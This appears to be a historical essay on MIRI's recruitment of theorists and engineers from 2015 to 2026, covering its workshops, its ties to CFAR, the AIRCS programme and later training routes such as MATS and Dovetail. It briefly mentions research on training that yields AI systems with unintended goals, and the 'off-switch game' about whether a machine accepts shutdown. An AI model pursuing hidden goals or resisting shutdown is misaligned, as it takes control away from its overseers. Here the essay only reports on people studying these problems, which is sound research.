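In *MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) assigned three texts by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski on how to give probabilities to logical statements. Fallenstein's was a LessWrong post about an agent that used such probabilities to make decisions. Eisenstat knew that similar agents behaved irrationally in simple cases, and wanted to find out whether this one did too. He also thought that many of Demski's conjectures would be easy to prove or refute. He was unsure how much his readers could follow, and told them which parts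 of Christiano's paper they could skip.

Four people came, including Eisenstat, and spent most of the time on that paper. They worked out why its method for updating probabilities made sense, and one of them noticed a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat (2015) concluded in *MIRIxUW workshop report* that first-order logic, the standard language for stating axioms and proofs, was the most important thing for the group to learn. He offered to lecture on it and passed on a textbook recommendation from Soares.

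That year Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture about using the lengths of proofs to reason about choices an agent does not make. Eisenstat showed that both it and a revised version were false. MIRI hired Eisenstat in 2017. But he had organised the Waterloo meeting and already understood the papers better than most of his guests, so his case is weak evidence about whether such groups could turn beginners into researchers.

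Also in 2015, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for technical discussion. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there that year. Many contained results not yet formally published, including much of the work of Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate. The forum also let MIRI see what people could do before it hired them. When MIRI announced Garrabrant's appointment, it mentioned the many new results he had been posting there.

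Research associates had mostly been unpaid, but after the 2015 fundraiser MIRI began to pay them for substantial work done from other institutions. Garrabrant and Demski both held paid associateships before joining full-time. Demski accepted a fellowship in 2016 on condition that he finish his doctorate, as MIRI (2016) reported that September. A paid associateship let MIRI and the researcher try working together for longer than a workshop allowed, without requiring a move to Berkeley.

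MIRI also took on three interns in 2015. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman tidied up and explained existing results. Jack Gallagher worked on type theory, a branch of logic that programmers can use to write proofs a computer can check. MIRI wanted to hire one or two type theory specialists and advertised a job, but it expected to hire its next few core researchers first, so Gallagher did the work in the meantime. None of the three interns was among MIRI's six research fellows in January 2017.

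### Fifty scientists in Berkeley

MIRI had also planned to pay professors' salaries for a summer so they could work with its staff. With help from its new advisers Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, both professors of computer science, it changed the plan to a series of shorter visits. From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI at MIRI's office.

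More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 present on an average day. They heard 17 talks and could join four weekend workshops. Three dealt with making AI systems easier to understand, more tolerant of errors and better at capturing what people want. The fourth, closer to MIRI's older work, covered models of agents and the dilemmas that arise between them. The workshop on specifying people's preferences attracted the most interest. Its subject was close to the problem Steinhardt had recommended in 2014.

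Some visitors, including Cosman, built small test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of tasks for learning programs, to illustrate problems such as how to interrupt a system safely. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of the Australian National University led work on games in which a machine has to infer a reward it cannot observe. Attendees thought the colloquium needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

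There is little sign that the colloquium brought MIRI new staff, though hiring alone would be an unfair measure because MIRI's stated purpose was to start conversations and collaborations. In September, MIRI announced Demski's fellowship and said that Ryan Carey, a data scientist, was joining its machine learning team as an assistant research fellow, a junior post for one or two years. Demski had been working on MIRI's problems since before the colloquium, and MIRI did not connect Carey's appointment with the colloquium.

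Two participants changed jobs within four months, but neither went to MIRI. By October, Christiano had moved from Berkeley to OpenAI, and Leike had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute. A few months later, MIRI researcher Critch began a two-year stay at Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as MIRI (2017) reported.

MIRI was not trying very hard to hire senior academics. When someone asked in October 2016 whether it had considered employing an experienced mathematician to supervise younger staff, it said it had decided against this because a lack of supervision was not what held its research back. The ability to turn informal problems into mathematics also did not seem to correlate with seniority. MIRI added that it would still gladly hire senior mathematicians who wanted to do the work.

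Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who could think about difficult philosophical questions and break off pieces to formalise. Soares added that such a person should have their own view of what it would take to make AI safe, and use it to choose problems. Both descriptions favoured people who had already thought about AI safety for a long time. An academic who had done excellent work on a related problem would not necessarily meet either.

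### Was CFAR a recruiting channel for MIRI?

By 2015 some CFAR supporters were uneasy about its relationship with MIRI. That December one reader complained that CFAR seemed to be shifting from teaching rationality to supplying MIRI with people. CFAR had largely dropped its earlier goals for the year to run the summer program, which it saw as a chance to show that its teaching could help people do important work.

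People took up the argument again in October 2021, in the comments on a LessWrong post by Taylor. One reader guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true in recent years but no longer was. Another former staff member, probably Duncan Sabien, distinguished the period from 2015 to 2018 from later years. The commenter recalled leaving CFAR gradually as its workshops for computer scientists were growing, which fits Timelines Wiki's account that Sabien went part-time in late 2018 and had left by April 2019.

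According to this account, most of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018 was not meant to recruit for MIRI. The summer fellows program was an exception, and staff also looked for promising people at ordinary workshops who might want to get more involved. CFAR's schedule supports this. It ran four standard workshops in 2015 and eight in 2017, and by July 2017 it had 909 alumni. *Several free CFAR summer programs on rationality* (2016) listed four programs, including a camp for high-school students and a workshop on AI safety strategy, and only one of the four was specifically for MIRI.

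MIRI depended on CFAR much more than CFAR's schedule suggests. Almost every theorist MIRI hired in these years had some connection with CFAR, and most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop. MIRI had six research fellows in January 2017. According to CFAR's case studies, CFAR had influenced the decisions of four of them to join MIRI (Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor and Garrabrant). A fifth, Critch, was one of CFAR's founders. The six would have made up less than 1% of CFAR's alumni, so an ordinary participant was very unlikely to end up at MIRI.

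It is harder to say how many of them MIRI would have hired anyway. If LaVictoire's figures are right and the workshop discouraged nobody from joining, there is an even chance that he would not have joined without CFAR. Adding Taylor's range of 10% to 50% gives an expected gain of 0.6 to 1 researcher from the two. These are guesses by people who liked the workshops, and CFAR published them to show its influence, but they suggest that CFAR mainly helped by persuading people MIRI already knew to take the job. MIRI (2017) called the workshops "a big assist to our work".

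In 2016 Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. It had doubts about CFAR's management, but thought the 2015 summer programme had succeeded in recruiting for MIRI. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that extra researchers at MIRI might be quite valuable. After evaluating MIRI's research it became much less optimistic, though it remained unsure, according to *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning, when it thought the field needed more people with that experience. By then CFAR was planning a workshop for machine learning researchers, starting on 30 August.

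## Workshops for computer scientists and unpublished research, 2018 to 2020

CFAR ran its workshop for machine learning researchers only once, in late summer 2016. About 23 people took most of the standard CFAR course, followed by a day on AI safety. In February 2018, CFAR started another series for people in computing, which it ran jointly with MIRI. By then, MIRI wanted to hire programmers.

MIRI began looking for "exceptional software engineers" in late 2017. It told donors in its year-end appeal that it was exploring new lines of research and wanted the engineers to try some of the ideas out in code (MIRI, 2017). It hoped to add about ten research staff in two years.

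### Programmers for private research

Soares (2018) outlined the new research in *2018 Update*. It grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had developed separately, and Fallenstein had begun an early version about three years before. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are very hard to understand. Soares wanted a method whose results people could understand from the start, even if it was slower. MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language, in which programs are built from mathematical functions, and they often thought about the code in terms of type theory.

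Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but could now use good engineers from many backgrounds. He wanted applicants about as able as a top Google programmer, and said they needed no doctorate, no experience of machine learning or research, and no "1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". In his 2012 plan, Muehlhauser had asked for something close to both. Soares still wanted people who cared about clearing up basic confusions about AI, and he warned that anyone uninterested in logical induction would probably not enjoy the new work either.

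In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them, a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default". He worried that a better understanding of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. This was hard to predict because nobody could say beforehand whether MIRI's results would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory, the two examples he compared. In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors cannot build up unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to inventing the programs that do.

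Soares also thought privacy would speed up the research. He and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. They would also save the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out working with people. This was a serious drawback for an institute that had found several of its theorists through their responses to its published problems. Soares himself had been able to read MIRI's papers in 2013 and write about them where MIRI would see it. A programmer in 2019 could learn Haskell and read about the aims of the new research, but because the research was unpublished, could not find mistakes in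 it or suggest improvements.

Applicants therefore had to rely heavily on their opinion of the people at MIRI. Buck Shlegeris, who became its main recruiter of engineers, had done so when he joined. He had been the first engineer at Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. He read much of what MIRI had published to judge whether its approach was good, and later thought he had done this badly. After a month's trial with Christiano at OpenAI, which did not offer him a job, he accepted an offer from MIRI. By his own account, he had no strong view of why its research made sense. Soares had impressed him with his ideas about computer science and physics, Yudkowsky seemed very clever from his writing, and Shlegeris thought his own skills would be useful there.

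In November 2019 Shlegeris took questions from the public about working at MIRI in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He accepted that engaging less with critics probably made it more likely that MIRI's whole approach was wrong. He thought the risk worth taking because AI safety, unlike physics, had no settled body of experts whose criticism would be reliable. He was more concerned about losing the help of outsiders who knew MIRI's work well, such as Christiano. Applicants also had a reason to want critics involved, since informed criticism is one of the few ways to judge an employer whose work they can't see.

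### Four days in Bodega Bay

The new series was called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). MIRI and CFAR held the workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast two hours' drive from Berkeley. Each lasted about four days and had around 15 participants. In *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI promised them free food, lodging and flights from anywhere in the world. MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking it thought suited the subject, and gave functional programmers as its example.

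Most sessions took place in small groups and lasted a little over an hour. Some taught CFAR's reasoning techniques, such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Participants practised the techniques on their own problems, which could be personal or about AI. They also did "circling", a group conversation in which people try to notice and say what they are feeling. Other sessions covered forecasts of AI progress, possible lines of research, and reasoning mistakes that people tend to make about AI risk in particular.

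Soares wrote in 2018 that the workshops were open only to people who Shlegeris thought were probably good enough technically for MIRI to hire. The rule was looser in practice. One participant had a doctorate in economics and did no computer science, and Shlegeris called the workshops "slightly badly named". He handled admissions, taught classes, led discussions about AI risk, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers, so candidates were often assessed by someone who had taught them.

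He also travelled to look for people, once leading a group of effective altruists along the East Coast of the United States for five days. They stopped at local effective altruism groups and at meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. He liked the result enough to suggest that staff of effective altruist organisations spend time working from cities where few of their colleagues lived. MIRI passed on the suggestion in its *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

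Edward Kmett was one of the best-known Haskell programmers when he joined MIRI in 2018. MIRI let him continue his existing interest in making programming languages both fast and highly reliable. He wrote in early 2020 that some of his projects needed too much outside feedback to be done in private, so he was mostly on the periphery of MIRI's private research and helped where it overlapped with what he knew. By then he had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI risk to sceptical programmers and mathematicians. He did not want to give people who trusted him a bad impression of MIRI.

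MIRI (2019) said Kmett's contacts made him a huge help with recruiting. His case suggests that MIRI could hire someone whose reputation had nothing to do with the rationalist community. But he too described himself as a long-time LessWrong reader who had never commented. He did not say whether he had started reading before MIRI hired him.

### How many people the workshops brought in

MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018, with about 120 participants in total if each had 15. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), one participant had joined the staff full-time by May 2019 and four had become interns. About ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other organisations working on AI safety.

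MIRI did not publish the cost of the AIRCS workshops. In 2018 it spent $3.75 million, about $950,000 more than planned. Around $300,000 of the extra money went on a new office, $170,000 on interns and $54,000 on grants that let two people take time off to retrain for AI safety work. That leaves about $430,000 for the workshops, higher legal fees and everything else. If half of that went to AIRCS, each workshop cost at least $27,000, more than five times the cost of a research workshop in 2013. MIRI could afford this because its budget grew from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years for general support, and MIRI planned to spend part of it on the workshops.

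By December 2019, after eight more workshops, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was due in February. MIRI said it typically drew its hires and job trials from AIRCS but did not say how many of the nine had come that way. Even if all of the first eight had, they would be only about one in thirty attendees, compared with one in five at the earlier research workshops. AIRCS recruited participants much more broadly and was also meant to supply recruits to other organisations.

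Few of the new staff were hired to work on theory. MIRI called both its mathematicians and its engineers "research staff", so its totals don't separate the two, but it named seven of the nine new staff. Kmett, James Payor and Ben Weinstein-Raun joined in 2018, and outsiders took all three to be engineers. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Seraphina Nix was finishing a degree in mathematics and Rafe Kennedy had studied physics and philosophy, but MIRI did not say what work they would do.

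The seventh, Evan Hubinger, was clearly a theory hire. He had designed a functional programming language, but MIRI hired him to study how training can produce a system whose goals differ from those its designers intended. MIRI had already seen him do this work, as he had been an intern there and had written a paper on the subject with Garrabrant and others.

MIRI still offered mathematicians the summer fellows program, which Soares recommended to people interested in agent foundations. More than 170 people applied for its 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before.

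### One candidate's application

Arthur Milchior, a logician, tried to get an internship at MIRI in 2019 and afterwards wrote a long account of the attempt. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to the account and to the discussion that followed with MIRI and CFAR staff.

Milchior discovered MIRI in the usual way, by reading HPMOR and then the book edition of the Sequences. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in effective altruism who could imagine wanting to work at MIRI to apply. Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, sometimes programmed and was only on the fringes of effective altruism, but he decided to apply and let MIRI judge whether he was suitable.

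He began with an online programming quiz, which he found very easy, and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he talked about himself and said that he had only skimmed MIRI's writing and was not convinced that AI posed a serious risk. He assumed this would end his application, but the second call went ahead, covering programming and theory with a short exercise. MIRI then invited him to an AIRCS workshop and set him a programming project that took 14 hours over two days.

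MIRI paid Milchior more for two hours of work on the project than a French doctoral student earned in a day. This surprised him, because he had spent hundreds of euros of his own money travelling to job interviews in France. He was also puzzled that MIRI had invited him to California before seeing whether he passed. Shlegeris later explained that he had expected Milchior to do well, and that Milchior had done so.

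Milchior still did not know what he would do if MIRI hired him, though the work seemed to involve type theory and category theory, which sounded like fun to him. He had hoped to find out at the workshop, but by then he was fairly sure MIRI would turn him down and thought it would be in bad taste to ask why it wanted developers.

About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote to say that MIRI did not want to go further with him "right now".

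Milchior thought his doubts had probably counted against him. He had kept saying he was not convinced the risk was so high, and a MIRI staff member had told him that his questions showed he did not really understand it. Shlegeris gave a different reason in a public reply, saying that he considered Milchior a very capable programmer who did not know enough about AI safety to be useful at MIRI immediately. Shlegeris had suspected this before the workshop, invited him as a gamble, and concluded there that the suspicion was right.

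The two explanations are hard to separate. Steinhardt had complained in 2013 that Yudkowsky judged people by how far they agreed with him. A recruiter who asks for a good grasp of AI safety can easily do the same, because the people who have studied MIRI's arguments longest are mostly those who found them convincing. But MIRI had known of Milchior's doubts since the first call and still paid for his project and his flight. It had also hired Kmett, who had his own priorities. Shlegeris could have made his reason easier to test by telling candidates beforehand what they needed to know, since much of the AI safety literature was public even if MIRI's new research was not. Milchior said he would have liked to hear this before the workshop but had not asked.

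### A hiring trial that asked for openness

Milchior enjoyed much of the workshop, but found it awkward to attend as a candidate for an internship. When the instructors asked participants to practise on a personal problem, his biggest was that he needed a salary, and the people helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. In circling, he was supposed to be honest about his feelings in front of the same people. On the last day, he filled in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew whether he had the internship.

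Milchior held back some of his views. In one session, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains with that of computers. By his figures, existing supercomputers should be able to simulate a human brain, and future ones might simulate the whole of evolution, yet nobody had done anything close to either. He asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior answered that a simulation would have to include the environment as well as the brains. His real objection, as someone who had taught programming, was that software does nothing until somebody with a precise plan has worked hard to make it run, so fast enough machines were no reason by themselves to expect such simulations. He didn't say this because it would be hard to explain and probably wouldn't have helped him get the job.

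On a walk at the beach, he told the recruiter that it was hard to attend a workshop that was also a job interview, and that it would be easier if he already had his answer. He quickly added that he was not asking for it. He later wrote that this was untrue, but he had feared that asking would reduce his chances.

The arrangement was also bad for MIRI. Shlegeris was trying to find out how Milchior thought about AI, but Milchior withheld his best argument because Shlegeris might hire him.

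Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward and said he wished he knew how to handle it better. He tried to be open with applicants and thought he did warn them, though Milchior did not remember a warning. Shlegeris could not have given an answer during the workshop because he still had to talk to his colleagues. Anna Salamon, who taught at the workshop, replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI and that the organisers hoped participants would go on to many kinds of AI safety work. She said they kept making small changes in response to comments like Milchior's, and that applying for a job may always be a bit awkward.

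Another LessWrong user defended the process, saying that several days of conversation let both sides learn far more about each other than a two-hour interview. The user thought most people at such events managed to ignore the effect on their careers, though the same tension ran through other rationalist and effective altruist gatherings. Both points are fair, but MIRI could have had long conversations with candidates without being present when they discussed their personal problems. CFAR staff who took no part in hiring could have led those exercises, and MIRI could have told candidates so at the start. With about 15 participants and a small staff who shared the teaching, this would have required some rearranging but had few drawbacks.

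Milchior's memory was imperfect, as he said himself. He reported that Salamon had given participants a rule against explaining AI risk to people who had not asked about it, because some people panic when they understand it. Salamon said she had only described her own habit. Another participant corrected Milchior's summary of a talk about simulating a worm's nervous system. But Milchior and Shlegeris agreed on nearly all the facts about how MIRI assessed him.

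### Had it become harder for mathematicians?

In October 2019 a LessWrong user asked whether a newcomer could still become a MIRI mathematician, as Soares had, and how long it would take. The user counted seven mathematicians and six engineers on MIRI's team page, treating anyone who had published on agent foundations as a mathematician, and could find no new mathematician since mid-2017.

The user listed possible reasons. OpenAI and other organisations now competed for the same people. In 2013 MIRI had stood for the whole field of AI safety, but by 2019 it represented one view within the field, so recruits had to accept that view as well as the importance of the subject. The research workshops had ended, and less of MIRI's work was public. MIRI might also have had enough mathematicians already, if adding more did not speed up the research. On the other hand, MIRI had more money and more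 people wanted to enter the field, which should have increased hiring. The user therefore guessed that MIRI's demand for mathematicians had fallen more than the supply.

MIRI's statements support this guess. In its review of 2018, MIRI wrote that the new research gained much more from a larger team than the older research did, and needed skills that were "a lot easier to hire for". The rise in applications to the summer program suggests no shortage of interested mathematicians. The older research had also become more private. Garrabrant, who led the work on agent foundations, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018, but more of the work stayed private than he expected.

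One reader hoped that somebody at MIRI would answer, but nobody did. Another, whose background was much like Soares's, had concluded that MIRI was "full" and had decided to take a degree in mathematics so as not to miss later opportunities. A third thought that quite a few people could produce useful work occasionally, but very few could do so often enough to justify a full-time job.

A month later, in his public question session, Shlegeris explained why MIRI had been slow to hire engineers. In November 2018 he had said that MIRI would take dozens if it could and would probably hire about ten within a year. It had hired about five. He had come to think that MIRI needed better engineers than he had first thought, because small differences in skill made large differences to such abstract work. Its Haskell code used advanced techniques that helped programmers who understood them and hindered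 others. MIRI had few managers, so engineers had to understand the whole project to decide for themselves what was worth doing. It also now preferred to try people out as interns before offering them permanent jobs.

MIRI had always looked for much the same qualities in its theorists, and seeking them again reversed part of the broader recruitment that Soares had announced a year earlier. Shlegeris emphasised that MIRI judged each case separately and had hired people who knew no Haskell. Still, he suggested that engineers who liked functional programming might take a Haskell job elsewhere and gamble on MIRI wanting them once they were very good. He felt slightly awkward about advising people to prepare for a single employer.

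This gamble was worse for mathematicians. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a later post, pointed out that someone who studies machine learning but fails to find work in AI safety can use at least some of that knowledge in a well-paid industry job, while knowledge of agent foundations is unlikely to be useful anywhere else.

At the end of 2019, MIRI expected to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and to run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020. It held its last AIRCS workshop early in 2020, before the pandemic.

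## The end of theory hiring, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas and relied more on remote work. Many of the researchers who lived and worked together in quarantine groups liked the arrangement so much that MIRI considered leaving Berkeley permanently. The AIRCS workshops did not restart after travel resumed. As of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning any but had not ruled out more. The summer fellows program also seems to have ended after 2019.

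By then MIRI also had less to recruit for. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not tell either. Some staff on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to different experiments.

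Money did not limit MIRI's hiring. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It skipped its winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to present to donors.

The older mathematical work continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents. The standard model starts with an agent and an environment, joined by fixed inputs and outputs. In Garrabrant's, the boundary between them depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. Garrabrant and Kosoy had both been working with MIRI since 2015, so these results provide little evidence about its ability to find new theorists. By the start of 2024, when researchers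 and engineers did not fit its unusual lines of work, MIRI often sent them to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### MIRI gives up its theory team

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. The change had begun in 2023, when ChatGPT and its successors brought AI risk to the attention of politicians and the public. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive, and MIRI said that technical research was no longer its top priority, "at least for the foreseeable future".

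In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. In 2012 a reader had warned Muehlhauser that his teenage recruits would need five to ten more years of study before they could do basic research. If the median estimate was right, a teenager who began studying in 2023 would have between zero and about four years to do research before artificial general intelligence arrived.

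One person at MIRI added a dissent to the new strategy, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could produce theory useful to regulators.

MIRI (2024) announced in June that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but they no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group under MIRI's charitable status with its own restricted funds. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, but did not explain why they rejected the separate group.

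A reader argued that if MIRI wanted a long pause in AI development, somebody would have to use the time to solve the alignment problem, and asked why MIRI didn't at least sponsor people who were trying. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied under the newsletter that MIRI (2024) had posted to LessWrong. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. He still thought it better that the work existed than not. His answer explains why MIRI would not pay for the research, but it's a weaker reason for refusing to pass on other people's money.

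Two commenters, however, saw a case for separation. One thought the researchers might find it easier to raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. The other had drafted an open letter against the decision, then talked to the team and concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

That organisation was never formed. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little funding. Its organisers expected the researchers to keep applying for money individually.

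Abram Demski was one of them. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted in August, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision, then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had no grant yet and had set up a page where readers could pay him monthly. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue his work, so he planned to keep studying when one intelligence can trust another, the question behind the Löbian obstacle.

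Demski also hoped to work more openly. Soares had expected privacy to speed up MIRI's research, but it seemed to Demski that it slowed the work down a lot by cutting off feedback. Secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never been clear what would happen if MIRI found something good enough to matter.

Two theorists seem to have stayed. In the spring of 2026, MIRI's *Team* page still listed under "Research" Benya Fallenstein, whom MIRI had hired in 2014, and Sam Eisenstat, the organiser of the Waterloo group. The page did not indicate whether they still worked on agent foundations.

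### Whom MIRI recruits now

That page listed 21 staff below the leadership. Ten worked in communications, writing or outreach, and four were technical governance researchers, who study how governments could limit AI and check that everyone complies.

MIRI's recruitment for this work resembles its old method in one respect, since it still likes to watch people work before hiring them. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, offered eight weeks of full-time research at $1,200 a week, mostly remote after a first week in Berkeley. One of the main goals was to find full-time staff. They wanted people who cared deeply about existential risk, had experience in research or policy, and could work alone for long stretches, but they did not ask for mathematics. A fellow might investigate whether inspectors could detect secret AI training on monitored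 chips, or search the history of arms control for ways to build trust between hostile states.

The fellowship was due to start early in 2026 but ran that summer. MIRI does not plan another in the near future. Its *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* includes the reading lists it prepared for the fellows. The guide covers roughly a newcomer's first couple of dozen hours after an introductory course, whereas Soares spent nearly 500 hours on the 2013 list.

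MIRI now relies on other organisations for much of the early training. It describes the backgrounds of four current or former members of its governance team, including a psychology graduate, a physicist and the lead designer of a popular video game. All four had earlier done research at MATS, a fellowship programme that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors. MIRI also still recruits through LessWrong. Duncan Sabien, formerly of CFAR, invited applications there to build on the success of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave a MIRI address for questions. Sabien has since closed applications.

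### How theorists enter the field today

Demski now teaches at MATS. Its autumn 2026 programme, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, included a theory track in which he led a group on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. MATS told applicants that fit was "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A philosopher with almost no mathematics might still be suitable but would struggle to produce or check proofs, while a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems were worth proving.

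Other groups on the track wanted different people. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit trying to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their behaviour, asked for a strong mathematics background. A group working on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems learn, looked for publications as evidence of research ability. The track took people from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, philosophy and economics, but gave more weight to difficult formal work that mentors could read. These criteria were much closer to what Muehlhauser's critics recommended in 2012 than to a search for contest medals.

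People who already do such research meet at Iliad, a free conference on the mathematics of alignment first held in 2024. Participants propose and lead their own sessions. Iliad expected more than 100 people in August 2025, with Garrabrant and the physicist James Crutchfield among those confirmed. *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* gave an expected attendance of 150 to 200 for 3 to 7 August 2026, over four times the number who came to MIRI's first seven research workshops combined. Iliad introduces people to one another but doesn't test them for an employer, because it has no jobs of its own to fill.

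Alex Altair, whom MIRI took on in 2012, leads Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, with a colleague. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the first round of the fellowship drew 14 applications. Altair interviewed four people, accepted three and added a fourth from an earlier project. He paid them $25 an hour, about $24,000 for the first 1,000 hours. The fellows spent most of the first three months learning the subject and had no results substantial enough for a paper.

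Altair turned some applicants away because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was too strong for him to help them. In *Work with me on agent foundations* he put himself at about the level of a second-year graduate student. A group like this can train beginners, but it can offer an accomplished mathematician little beyond problems to work on.

For 2026, Dovetail had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and room for roughly four to six people, from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Dovetail paid £30 an hour for ten weeks. It interviewed each promising candidate twice, then paid £200 for a written research proposal that should take six to ten hours. A proposal shows how someone chooses and states a problem, which contest scores do not. It also takes much less of an applicant's time than four days in Bodega Bay,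 and doesn't require applicants to discuss their feelings with the recruiter.

### Do the new routes reach further into universities?

Other organisations have advertised to theorists with no background in AI safety. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute's bulletin carried a call from Dovetail, which wanted people with strong mathematical research ability "regardless of prior experience in AI safety" (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute advertised to users of Lean, a program that checks proofs. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) told them about a £15 million research fund and a three-day meeting in London. Both were meant to bring in more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory, including people who had never worked on AI safety.

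Universities have also begun to teach some of the material. In the autumn of 2026 the computer scientist Aaron Roth taught a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* covers the "off-switch game", a mathematical treatment of whether a machine will let someone turn it off. Yudkowsky had needed several attempts to explain a version of that problem to Steinhardt in 2013. The reading list includes a 2017 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell.

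Senior academics are starting institutes themselves. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which aims to define safety goals exactly and then design systems that provably meet them. MIRI never hired anyone of comparable standing to Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Later that month, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and will lead as scientific director. It will hold seminars and working groups like a university mathematics department, and its first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe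 superintelligence*.

The people who enter agent foundations may not be very different from those MIRI recruited. Some of Altair's first applicants already belonged in spirit to the LessWrong community, while others seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. He rejected those who were clearly not interested in agent foundations. One later fellow had been reading LessWrong since 2023 and found the Sequences revealing. Dovetail also lists a Harvard undergraduate who had been an Atlas Fellow, and a master's student at Imperial College London. Knowing where these students study is not enough to determine whether they came to the field through their university or through the rationalist community.

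### When machines can prove the theorems

In 2012 MIRI wanted people who could invent and prove a lot of new mathematics. AI systems have since helped settle several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) takes up the mathematician Terence Tao's argument that journals, prizes and careers grew up around proofs because proofs were scarce. Now that proofs are plentiful, "the main bottleneck is no longer finding proofs, but our imagination". Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly tells departments that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing fast, and that departments must change their incentives too.

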